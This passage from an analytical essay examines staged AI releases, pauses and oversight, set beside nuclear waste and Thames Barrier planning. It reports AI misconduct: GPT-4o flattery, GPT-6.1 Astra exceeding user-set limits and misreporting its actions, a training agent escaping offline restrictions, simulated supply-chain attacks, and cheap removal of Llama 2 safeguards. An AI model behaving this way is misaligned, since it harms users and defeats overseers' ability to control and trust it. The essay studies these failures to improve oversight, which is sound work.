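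The US Congress is not obviously such a legislature. Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, note that it passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. They agree with Rinehart that governments are bad at predicting technology and that regulation is hard to change once in place. They cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which tried to regulate home taping but which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost at once. But they think a government that only waits loses the option that waiting is meant to preserve. Recruiting experts, setting up secure channels for information and designing legal powers all take years. If a government starts this work only when the danger is unmistakable, it will probably be too late for a measured response.

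Under the approach they call radical optionality, governments would avoid heavy rules for now and spend almost without limit on being able to write good ones later. That means requiring companies to report to regulators and publish their safety policies, protecting whistleblowers, paying for staff and independent testing, and helping laboratories guard their model weights. They argue that such measures barely slow companies down. For example, a rule the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to each send the Commerce Department one email every few months. They also argue that, given the stakes, a given measure would be worth funding even with a 95% chance that the money is wasted.

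This fills the largest gap in Rinehart's argument. He writes that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention", but markets and courts detect only harms that have already reached somebody. A developer's test results on an unreleased model stay inside the company unless a law or an agreement requires their disclosure. Section 215 is an example of the same problem in government. Congress renewed the power several times without properly debating the bulk collection, because the people who knew about it were not free to say so.

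The record gives less support to two other parts of the plan. Winter and Bullock treat heavy rules as hard to undo and information-gathering as a safe foundation. But the proposed reporting rule disappeared after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in 2025. Light measures are easy to adopt partly because they are easy to drop, and dropping them can mean losing expertise that took years to build. To prevent this, Winter and Bullock want Congress to establish CAISI, the federal body that tests AI models, in statute, but they also worry about congressional inaction. California and New York, however, have passed their own transparency laws.

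They therefore oppose overriding state AI laws before a federal replacement exists. A budget bill before Congress in June 2025 would have barred states from enforcing AI regulation for ten years, but the Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1. People who value the option to wait have reason to share this objection, because a ten-year ban is itself an early commitment made under uncertainty, and Congress would probably not get round to reversing it.

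The plan's other weakness is that it prepares governments to act without settling when they should. In a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) admits he can't promise that everyone will agree on when AI has become dangerous enough to regulate. The research on companies described earlier suggests that people who don't settle this in advance tend to find reasons to carry on. Critics also fear the opposite, that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock take that seriously enough to leave wider emergency powers off their list.

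Their essay briefly mentions a partial answer, the if-then commitment. This is a rule that takes effect when a stated condition occurs, such as a model passing a given test of its ability to attack computer networks. It works like a sunrise clause triggered by evidence instead of a date, much as the Commission first proposed for its high-risk duties. A legislature could pass one now and add a sunset clause in case the condition never occurs. Legislators would then argue about the threshold before any particular company was about to cross it.

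They would have to let somebody update the test. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock say that the Chinese company DeepSeek made this cutoff more or less obsolete within months by building a leading model on a base whose final training run apparently cost under $6 million. That figure leaves out earlier research, so the example is less clear-cut than they suggest. But changing the cutoff would have required a new statute.

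Letting an agency decide whether the condition has been met is quicker, but it matters who controls the agency. A reader commenting on Bullock's article noted that on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court had ended the independence of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency whose powers Rinehart counts among the existing safeguards. The president can now remove its commissioners at will. A president who disliked a finding that the condition had been met could replace the people who made it.

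## Staged releases, pauses and reversals at AI companies

While legislatures debate when to act, AI companies have released some models in stages, held others back and occasionally withdrawn one. The companies write their own rules for these decisions and usually judge for themselves whether a model has met them.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text for several convincing paragraphs. OpenAI initially withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, fearing that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others online and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It published a version with 124 million parameters instead, followed by versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, and the full model in November.

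OpenAI wanted to study the risks of each version before publishing a larger one. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical history on techtrenches.dev, credits this strategy to OpenAI's policy team under Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic.

Between the staged releases of GPT-2, OpenAI gave outside researchers early access to the larger versions to study their risks. In one survey, people gave text from the full model an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version. Other researchers showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company thought it too unreliable to use alone. By November, OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse.

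The credibility scores were useful evidence for the final release decision because they suggested that the full model would add little to the danger from what was already public. The absence of observed misuse was weaker evidence, since nine months is a short time for criminals to take up a new tool and few would have disclosed using it.

Each step was also irreversible, since nobody can recall published weights. A rival could take the step first. In August 2019 two Brown University graduates trained and published their own copy of the full-sized model, using about $50,000 of cloud computing. For the last three months of the staged release, OpenAI was holding back a model that people could already get a copy of elsewhere.

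### What wider access can find

Each widening of access lets a company see rarer faults. If a harm strikes at random with probability p in each use, the chance of seeing at least one case in n uses is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a harm occurs on average once in 100,000 uses, the chance that it has occurred at least once reaches 95% after about 300,000 uses. The same multiple of three applies to any rare harm, so a harm that occurs once in a million uses takes about three million uses to reach 95%.

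| Uses observed | Chance of at least one case | Expected number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 300,000 | 95% | 3 |
| 20 million | Practically certain | 200 |

A thousand employees who each use a model 20 times a day will use it 300,000 times in 15 days, enough to produce about three cases of a fault that occurs once in 100,000 uses. A million customers using it at the same rate would reach 300,000 uses in about 20 minutes, but would produce 200 cases by the end of the first day. The slower stage finds the same fault with far fewer cases, provided the company then acts on the first one.

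The formula assumes that somebody recognises the harm and reports it. If users report only one case in ten, the company needs three million uses to have a 95% chance of hearing about at least one. It needs far more if the harm looks like something that happens anyway. Suppose 10 in 100,000 conversations end with a distressed user whatever the model does, and a new version raises this to 11. No single case would look unusual, and the company would need about 16 million conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

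It also assumes that the uses are independent. Suppose the harm affects only one person in a thousand, and occurs in one in 100 of that person's uses. The overall rate is still one in 100,000. But if 300 testers use the model 1,000 times each, there is only a 26% chance that any of them is vulnerable, so the company will probably not see the harm in those 300,000 uses. The 95% figure would hold if 300,000 people used the model once each. A company's own staff are an especially poor sample here, because they know more about AI than most customers do.

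Some harms are hard to catch through a staged release. A criminal who finds a way around a model's safeguards during a limited release has reason not to use it until the model has more users. Dependence on a chatbot may take months to develop, so a week of use might not reveal it, even among a hundred million users. And when a single case of harm would be a catastrophe, waiting for one to occur defeats the purpose of releasing in stages.

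OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model that could work on its own for long periods. That use exposed failures that the pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole runs of work and then restored limited access. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so a company also needs to monitor real use closely and be able to pause or roll back.

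### Two reversals in 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it flattered them. According to OpenAI, it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people towards impulsive actions. On Sunday 27 April the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

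This fault was common enough to find in fewer than 300,000 uses. OpenAI had tried the update on a small share of users, who seemed to like it, and its standard test results looked good. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery and released the update because of the trial and test results. It later called that the wrong decision and traced part of the problem to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, since people often approve of answers that agree with them.

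An AI adviser given the same test scores and user ratings would probably have recommended the release too. The testers' unease could have stopped it, but the release criteria did not take that unease into account. OpenAI later said it would treat such behavioural concerns as a reason to block a launch, even when the metrics are good.

The other reversal restored a model that OpenAI had removed. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they had built their work around the old model and some because they were attached to its manner. Within about a day Sam Altman said that paying users could have it back, and he later called the abrupt removal a mistake. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice, after reporting that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day.

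In both cases OpenAI could easily restore the software because the model ran on its own servers. Undoing the flattering update cost little and took about four days, so the update was close to a grade 1 decision on the reversibility scale used earlier. However, restoring the earlier version did not help anyone who had quit a job or stopped a medicine because of a flattering answer during those days.

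GPT-4o itself had been in ChatGPT for fifteen months, and it had become harder to remove as users grew used to it. OpenAI could not sustain its overnight removal of the model, but was able to remove it six months later, when nearly everyone had moved on. Two cases can't establish a general rule, but they fit the idea that a hosted model becomes harder to withdraw the longer people rely on it. A company that wants to be able to withdraw a model would do well to tell users from the start that access may end, and to practise ending it while few people depend on it.

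### Mythos behind a gate

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find thousands of unknown flaws across all the leading browsers and operating systems. Anthropic judged the model too dangerous for general release and offered it only to around forty companies, so that they could find and fix weaknesses before attackers had similar tools.

Unlike most of the stages described so far, Anthropic used this one mainly to give defenders time, and only secondarily to learn about the model, so its value depended on keeping other people out. According to techtrenches.dev, an unauthorised group reached Mythos through a contractor's access on the day of the announcement. If the group only used a login and never held the weights, Anthropic could still shut it out, which would have been impossible after publishing the weights.

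*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's claim that Anthropic held Mythos back for four months. Amodei wrote that the company had probably given up a significant part of its lead of several months by waiting. The figure is his own, and no one can observe how the market would have looked if Anthropic had sold the model in February.

### From GPT-6 Astra to a model that failed

OpenAI's gates depend on how dangerous a model's abilities are. Its *Preparedness Framework* says that the company will not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risks. For a model that reaches "Critical", safeguards must also be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards to require, the company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and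 a board committee oversees the decision.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and feedback, while it prepared a new version of these rules. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated GPT-6 Astra the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI said that, with the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

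The rollout began two days later with a limited set of organisations. OpenAI said paying ChatGPT users and software developers would get the model over the following days, in a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. It planned to offer the fuller abilities through a vetted programme for people who defend computer systems.

OpenAI therefore staged the release by user and by use, and staging by use probably mattered more. A gap of a few days between the first customers and the paying public leaves time to catch little beyond frequent faults. OpenAI can restrict the hacking abilities to a vetted group for as long as it likes, and it can widen or shrink that group.

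Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations. In such an attack, the intruder corrupts software that other people install. The institute reported this on 28 September, more than three weeks after the rollout began, and stressed that it had used only simulations. It tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, so the result describes the model's tendencies rather than the behaviour customers would have seen.

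On the same day, the press learned that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The new model was better at finishing difficult tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). She also described a trade-off in which training a model to push through obstacles makes it more likely to push through ones it should respect.

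Adner and Levinthal's test for whether an organisation really uses options is whether it sometimes abandons projects. OpenAI passes in that it gave up a launch that was weeks away, but it has not abandoned the project. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the company will look for the cause of the regression and keep refining the underlying model. That is reasonable product development, but it creates the danger described earlier, in which a team repeats a test until the model passes. If a later version passes the tests that revealed the regression, OpenAI will need fresh tests to know whether it removed the fault or only hid it.

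A separate halt began on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past restrictions meant to keep it offline and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, but the company took about two and a half hours to stop the run. It then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. GPT-6.1 Astra was not the model involved, according to Mint. The two halts are therefore evidence about different gates, since Astra was a finished model stopped on the results of planned tests and this was an emergency stop after a failure.

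### Reviews between research, staff and the public

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's path to release into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before each move to the next stage, the model must pass a safety review that assesses both the model and its safeguards, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document.

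OpenAI tests whether a model behaves as intended, and whether people can monitor what it is doing, before employees may use it in their ordinary work. Some tests check for particular failures, such as bypassing safety restrictions. Others replay records of earlier internal coding sessions to see how the new model would have acted. The company regards internal use as a large change in risk because it gives the model access to the internet, staff messages and OpenAI's own source code.

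The next check comes before public release. OpenAI runs more evaluations, tests the model's robustness with automated attacks and publishes the results in a "system card". It also brings in outside testers for its most capable models. Reviewers re-examine the warnings that monitoring raised during staff use to see whether the model's underlying behaviour has changed.

That last check makes this a fully staged decision, because evidence from one stage affects whether the next goes ahead. The dates in the EU's AI Act don't depend on evidence in this way. The weak point is that OpenAI oversees its own decisions. Its Safety Advisory Group may check them at each stage and a committee of its board supervises them, but under the Preparedness Framework the leadership could overrule the advisers.

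OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says that developers should also have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, the evidence-based argument about risk that aviation and nuclear power require. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that it will be hard to make such arguments as rigorous for AI, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody designed.

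### Anthropic's three delays

Amodei's essay of 30 November announced three separate steps, which some headlines ran together.

Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pretraining (the long first stage of training) from November to January. It wanted the extra time, six weeks or more, to guard its weights better and to work on the model's alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no safety incident prompted the delay. He called six weeks substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* adds that he will extend the delay if progress on safety falls short by January.

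A new frontier model cannot be used to improve later models until after a 14-day wait, except in work on alignment, security and safety. Amodei calls the wait an experiment.

Anthropic's remaining step was to pause the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous requests, improve. It had found that the classifiers were below the standard that more capable models need. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company had also delayed full internal use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

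Only the hold on release is clearly a gate, because a test result triggered it and a better result should end it. The 14 days are a waiting period, which ends regardless of what anyone finds. The pretraining delay falls between the two. A poor result could prolong it, but the essay as published leaves Anthropic to decide what "satisfied" means.

The company kept selling new products during the hold. Scripps News noted that it had continued to release models in recent months, including updates to its Mythos and Fable lines. techtrenches.dev gives the dates as 22 September for Claude Opus 5.5 and 9 November for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and argues that everything Anthropic needed to sell that quarter arrived on schedule. Even so, the delays affect what the company can sell next year, so their cost is hard to see from outside.

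### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Nine months earlier, Anthropic had withdrawn a stronger promise. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop scaling up its models, or delay deploying them, whenever its safety measures fell behind what the models' abilities required, regardless of what competitors did.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the earlier promise. Anthropic would now consider delaying development if it had a significant lead and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant, but it would not stop alone without such a lead. It replaced the promise with published safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

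Supporters of looser policies add that a company's practices can influence regulation even if the company is free to change them. If several developers adopt a safety measure, legislators can more easily require it of everyone. On this view, revisable policies let companies test measures that may later become law.

Unlike the new policy, the old pledge nevertheless gave rivals, employees and regulators advance notice of what Anthropic would do if stopping became expensive, which is when a promise is worth having. Its removal is a clear example of the problem Adner and Levinthal described, in which an organisation reconsiders its stopping rule as the time to apply it approaches. Kaplan's argument is also reasonable, since a company that stopped alone might only hand the lead to a less careful one. But that risk was equally foreseeable in 2023, so either the original promise was a mistake or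 the company's view of the race had changed.

Anthropic went further in November than its revised policy required. It delayed a training run while saying that its American rivals were only months behind or ahead. Outsiders can welcome the delay but can't rely on it happening again. In the same essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. thezvi finds no explanation of how Amodei would discover this and then act on it, which leaves the promise without a defined trigger.

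### Who can check a delay

Critics see a more basic problem, which is that outsiders can see little of a pause inside a company. Techtrenches.dev points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day in January when pretraining starts. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the time on later stages of training anyway. If so, it would have presented part of its normal cycle as a sacrifice.

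A possible financial motive adds to the suspicion. Anthropic went public on 19 November, eleven days before the essay appeared, raising $81 billion, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay. The critic concedes that the timing proves nothing and that index funds had to buy the shares that day, which explains some unknown part of the rise.

Another reader of the post replied that someone would blow the whistle if Anthropic used a public pause as cover for racing ahead. The critic's own account contains better evidence. Anthropic had already disclosed in its prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it had delayed pretraining a new model for more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The critic accepts for that reason that Anthropic moved something. The filing makes it unlikely that Anthropic invented the delay for the essay, though it doesn't establish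 the original schedule or how much the delay hurt.

Outside evaluators could supply what is missing. Anthropic has given staff from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models, according to CyberScoop. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, had already worked inside the company from August to October and reported that its models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic let METR publish this finding, though it was uncomfortable for a company calling for a slower pace, but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

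In November, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Apollo Research will test whether models could secretly work against their developers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

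Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI matter especially for checking a pause. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes Apollo's summary of them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. An employee's report that a paused run had quietly continued would therefore give the assessor a useful lead, but the assessor would still need a record to prove it.

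Different steps leave very different traces:

| Step | What people outside the company can see |
|---|---|
| Withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update | Users saw the behaviour appear and disappear |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | No launch took place; the test results are OpenAI's |
| Hold on Anthropic's newer models | No launch took place; the standard and the models are unknown |
| Six-week delay to pretraining | A statement in the prospectus, but no original date |
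| 14-day wait before research use | Nothing, unless an evaluator checks the company's logs |

The last two rows would be easy to improve. Anthropic could file the planned start of each large training run with an evaluator before deciding whether to delay it, just as an adviser should record a forecast before a stage begins. To check the 14 days, the evaluator would need the date training ended and a log of every job that used the model. It would also have to judge which jobs counted as safety work, which techtrenches.dev thinks the company will define in its own favour.

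Better checks would also help the companies. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report, says that OpenAI described its autumn pause as having hurt it competitively, and complained that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. A company has less reason to hold back if it cannot see its rivals doing the same. OpenAI proposed common standards that would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model passed a set level of capability. It favours measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text, combined with other evaluations. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories' scores are hard to compare and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot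 verify the figures that OpenAI has published.

### What the companies' own reports can establish

These cases show that AI companies sometimes cancel or delay releases, and that they can withdraw a hosted model within days. OpenAI cancelled a launch, Anthropic kept a valuable model from most of its customers for months, and both accepted delays that their investors might not have chosen. Customers could see the results, so neither finding depends much on trusting the companies.

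These cases don't show whether stopping prevented any harm, because nobody can observe what would have happened if, say, Anthropic had sold Mythos in February. The flattering version of GPT-4o is the only case here in which the public saw the harm before the company acted. The record is also selective, because a company has reason to publicise a pause that makes it look careful and much less reason to mention a review at which its leaders overruled their advisers. Academic journals gave a similarly selective picture of nudges.

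Lawsuits may fill some of the gaps. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that California's attorney general described the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". If the case goes ahead, the state can demand internal documents, though it will be looking for failures rather than a fair sample of OpenAI's decisions.

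Outsiders would learn more if companies regularly published how many models came up for review at each gate and how many the reviewers turned back. In the earlier example, 30% of models were faulty and the pilot caught half of them, so about 15% of models should fail. At that rate, a company would have only a 4% chance of passing 20 models in a row. If it reported 20 passes and no failures, either its models were probably much sounder than the example assumes or its gate was much weaker, and an evaluator with access to the test results could find out which.

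## Which one-way decisions can be broken into steps

In most of the cases where an AI company held back or withdrew a model, the model ran on the company's own servers, and the company could simply switch it off. Many decisions about AI don't come with a switch. Whether people can still take such a decision in steps depends on four tests:

1. Does a smaller version of the decision exist?
2. Does the smaller version carry the same danger as the full one?
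3. Can people undo a step, at what cost and how fast?
4. Will someone still have the power and the will to stop?

A one-way decision can usefully be broken into steps only if people can try a smaller version that carries the same danger. A version without that danger teaches them only that something else is safe. They also need to be able and willing to undo the step, or they will learn about the danger too late to use the lesson.

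Governments faced these problems before AI, in burying nuclear waste and in protecting London from floods.

### A repository that never reached its pilot

High-level nuclear waste stays dangerous for many thousands of years, and a country that buries it in rock intends to leave it there. In the early 2000s, the US Department of Energy was planning to bury 70,000 metric tons of it under Yucca Mountain in Nevada and asked the national science academies how to do so in stages. The National Research Council's *One Step at a Time* (2003) gave their answer.

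The council's committee distinguished linear from adaptive staging. In linear staging, managers follow one predetermined path, and each stage is a milestone at which they revise the budget and schedule. In adaptive staging, what they learn can change the path and even the destination. Between stages they hold a "Decision Point", where they gather what they have learned, update the safety assessment, publish the findings, discuss them with the people affected and explicitly consider returning to an earlier stage. Work can continue in the meantime if the project is going well.

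The committee recommended starting with simulated waste that was not radioactive, then placing a small amount of real waste in one section of the mountain. It wanted the department to demonstrate that workers could take the waste out again, and to assess the safety of the full 70,000 tons before any of this began. The safety assessment deals with the danger test. A few containers would not heat the rock as thousands would, and a leak might take centuries to appear, so the department had to calculate these effects because a pilot could not show them.

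The committee admitted that its approach was "untried", and it remains untried at Yucca Mountain. The department applied for a licence in 2008, and two years later the Obama administration moved to end the project. OKDiario's *America built a nuclear tomb under the Nevada desert* reports that Congress's auditors found the department had given no technical or safety reason for ending it, and puts the spending at nearly $15 billion. Federal law still designates the site, but licensing is suspended and there is no opening date, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *America’s Nuclear Waste Impasse*.

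Meanwhile, more than 95,000 metric tons of waste have piled up around the country (Patteson, 2026, *Five states selected as candidates for nuclear waste storage*). In July 2026 the department announced preliminary agreements with five other states. It expects Congress will have to change the clause that makes Yucca Mountain the only permitted site (Pahrump Valley Times, *Nevada senators want to ensure Yucca Mountain nuclear repository ‘remains dead’*).

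The engineering would have allowed a staged start, since a smaller version existed and workers could have removed the waste while the tunnels stayed open. The problem was who could stop the project, and for what reasons. Congress had chosen Nevada in 1987 despite the state's opposition, so Nevadans had reason to see even a small reversible pilot as the first delivery of the full 70,000 tons, and they fought the project from outside instead of relying on a Decision Point within it.

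The same suspicion affects temporary storage. Homeland Security Newswire asks what assurance a community has that waste it accepts temporarily will ever leave. In West Virginia, residents learned of a proposed site only after the state had submitted it, and the governor withdrew the state from consideration. In Finland, by contrast, the municipality of Eurajoki consented before parliament approved the site in 2001. In 2024, the company building the repository rehearsed with canisters that held no spent fuel, much as the American committee had suggested.

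People will accept a trial as reversible only if they believe someone will reverse it. A developer that calls a release "experimental" after signing long-term customers has the same problem as the Energy Department.

### A barrier that London need not replace yet

The Thames Barrier, a row of movable steel gates across the river, has protected London from tidal surges since 1982, about three decades after the disastrous 1953 flood that prompted it. Rising seas will eventually make it inadequate, but nobody knows when.

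The Environment Agency, which manages England's flood defences, published its Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2012. The plan keeps several long-term options open, including improving the barrier and building a new one, and sets out the sea levels that each could cope with. To decide when to choose, the agency works backwards from the level at which today's defences would fail:

trigger level = failure level − (yearly rise × years needed to respond)

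If a new barrier takes 30 years and the sea rises 8 millimetres a year, the government has to commit while the water is still 24 centimetres below the failure level. If the rise speeds up to 15 millimetres a year, the margin has to be 45 centimetres.

The agency tracks ten indicators, such as the sea level, the condition of the river walls and how often the barrier closes. Frequent closures wear the barrier out, and it closed 50 times in the stormy winter of 2013–14. After its ten-year review, the agency moved the deadline for raising the walls upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. It now wants a decision on the barrier's future by 2040, so that its replacement or upgrade is ready by 2070.

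So far the plan has worked as advocates of staging describe, because new evidence changed the dates. It also passes most of the tests. Higher walls protect against floods and give planners more time. If the sea rises more slowly than expected, the walls will only have been built early, and planners can release the land they kept free for a new barrier. The danger also grows slowly enough to measure. The last test applies in reverse and is hard to meet, because the government in 2040 will have to start an expensive project for a flood that may be decades away.

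AI policy could use the same lead-time calculation. Suppose a dangerous ability doubles every four months and a government needs a year to respond. The government must act when the ability has reached one-eighth of the dangerous level, which will look premature to almost everyone. Unlike the sea, an AI ability may also jump, and then no trigger based on its past growth gives enough warning.

### Publishing a model's weights

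A company can widen access to a model for a long time before it publishes the weights. It can let vetted customers use the model on its servers, then let everyone use it, then let customers adapt it by further training while the model stays on those servers. The company can still cut off access at any of these steps.

Hosting a model before publishing its weights reveals ordinary faults, but it is a poor test of the danger that matters most. Users of a hosted model work behind the company's filters, while people who hold the weights can remove the safeguards. In 2023, researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 chat models with less than $200 of computing. A year without incidents on the company's servers is therefore weak evidence of what will happen after publication.

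A closer substitute is for the company's own staff to attack the model deliberately. OpenAI did this in 2025 before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models, a release it had postponed to run further safety tests. Its researchers trained a copy to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. The copy was weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level, and was not much more capable than other published models.

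The result of that test can become outdated, though. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that new prompting methods could make an old model perform much better on critical tests. A company can respond to such a discovery while the model is on its own servers, but not after outsiders have the weights.

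Giving the weights to a few trusted outsiders is not a safe intermediate stage either. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them publicly online. Once any outsider has a copy, the company should assume it cannot reverse the release.

A company can still make the last step smaller by waiting until other developers have published models of similar ability. Its own release would still be irreversible but would add little danger, though the company would lose the advantage of being early. An AI adviser can help by making forecasts that people can check before publication, such as how far the internal attack will get and when comparable weights will be public.

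### The research model, stage by stage

In the running example, the developer's first plan for letting its new model do AI research had three scored predictions and took 23 weeks. A fuller plan draws on what went wrong in other people's trials.

Before week 0, the leadership writes down which results will make it hold the rollout, and gives this list and the adviser's sealed forecasts to an outside evaluator. It picks the pilot team at random, because volunteers would be the most enthusiastic. It also has its software tag every change the new model makes or edits. All the figures are illustrative.

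| Weeks | What the new model may do | Adviser's recorded prediction | The leadership holds if | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Safety testers run 500 tasks, without internet access | At most two breaches of permission (probability 0.8) | There are more than five breaches, or any attempt to hide one | Switch it off; no work depends on it |
| 4–10 | One team uses it on a copy of the code, and people review every change | Reviewers reject at most 10% of changes (0.9) | Reviewers reject over 20%, or find one change with a hidden purpose | Delete the copy |
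| 10–23 | No teams use it at some sites, half at others, all at the rest; the permission lapses in week 23 | Teams finish 20% more experiments in the trial, and would finish 10% more in company-wide use | Faults rise with the share of teams using it, or output falls below its old level when teams do without it for two weeks | Withdraw it and recheck every tagged change |
| 23–31 | Research use continues only if the leadership renews it; testers plant known faults in small models that help train others | Tests catch at least nine of ten planted faults (0.8) | Tests miss more than one | Delete the small models |
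| From 31 | It works on the successor, which stays in a sealed system | The successor passes the tests of weeks 0–4 (0.9) | The successor fails any of them | Delete the successor and restart from the code and data saved in week 31 |

The tags matter most between weeks 10 and 23. Suppose the model makes 400 changes a week and a person needs half an hour to recheck one. Each week of use then adds 200 hours to the work of going back, or 2,600 hours by week 23. If the model makes a fifth of the company's changes and nobody has tagged them, staff will have to recheck all the company's changes from those weeks, which takes 13,000 hours.

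The rehearsal in weeks 23 to 31 addresses the danger that the earlier stages can't reproduce, a fault that passes from one model to the next, but it still provides only weak evidence. Tests that catch all ten planted faults could still miss one real fault in four, since tests with a 75% detection rate would catch all ten about 6% of the time. The planted faults are also limited to those somebody thought of, so the tests may miss kinds that nobody anticipated.

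If four gates each independently catch 30% of faulty models, together they catch 76%. A new model with a 0.7 chance of being sound would have a chance of about 0.91 after passing all four. If the gates tend to miss the same faults, the gain is smaller.

The decision in the last row is reversible while the successor stays sealed, because the developer can delete the successor and lose only time and computing. The decision becomes irreversible once the successor starts writing the company's code or serving customers. The plan therefore postpones the one-way step, and the successor should go through the same table before anyone uses it. Adner and Levinthal warned that managers tend to find reasons to continue, so the permission in week 23 lapses unless the leadership renews it.

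### A larger training run

Small versions of a training run use little computing, and developers make many of them. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had forecast the model's final prediction error from runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of the computing. It also forecast the score on a coding test from runs a thousandth of the size. But it could not forecast every ability. On one reasoning task, earlier models had done worse as they grew, and GPT-4 reversed the trend. So small runs are a good guide to overall skill but a less reliable guide to particular abilities, including dangerous ones.

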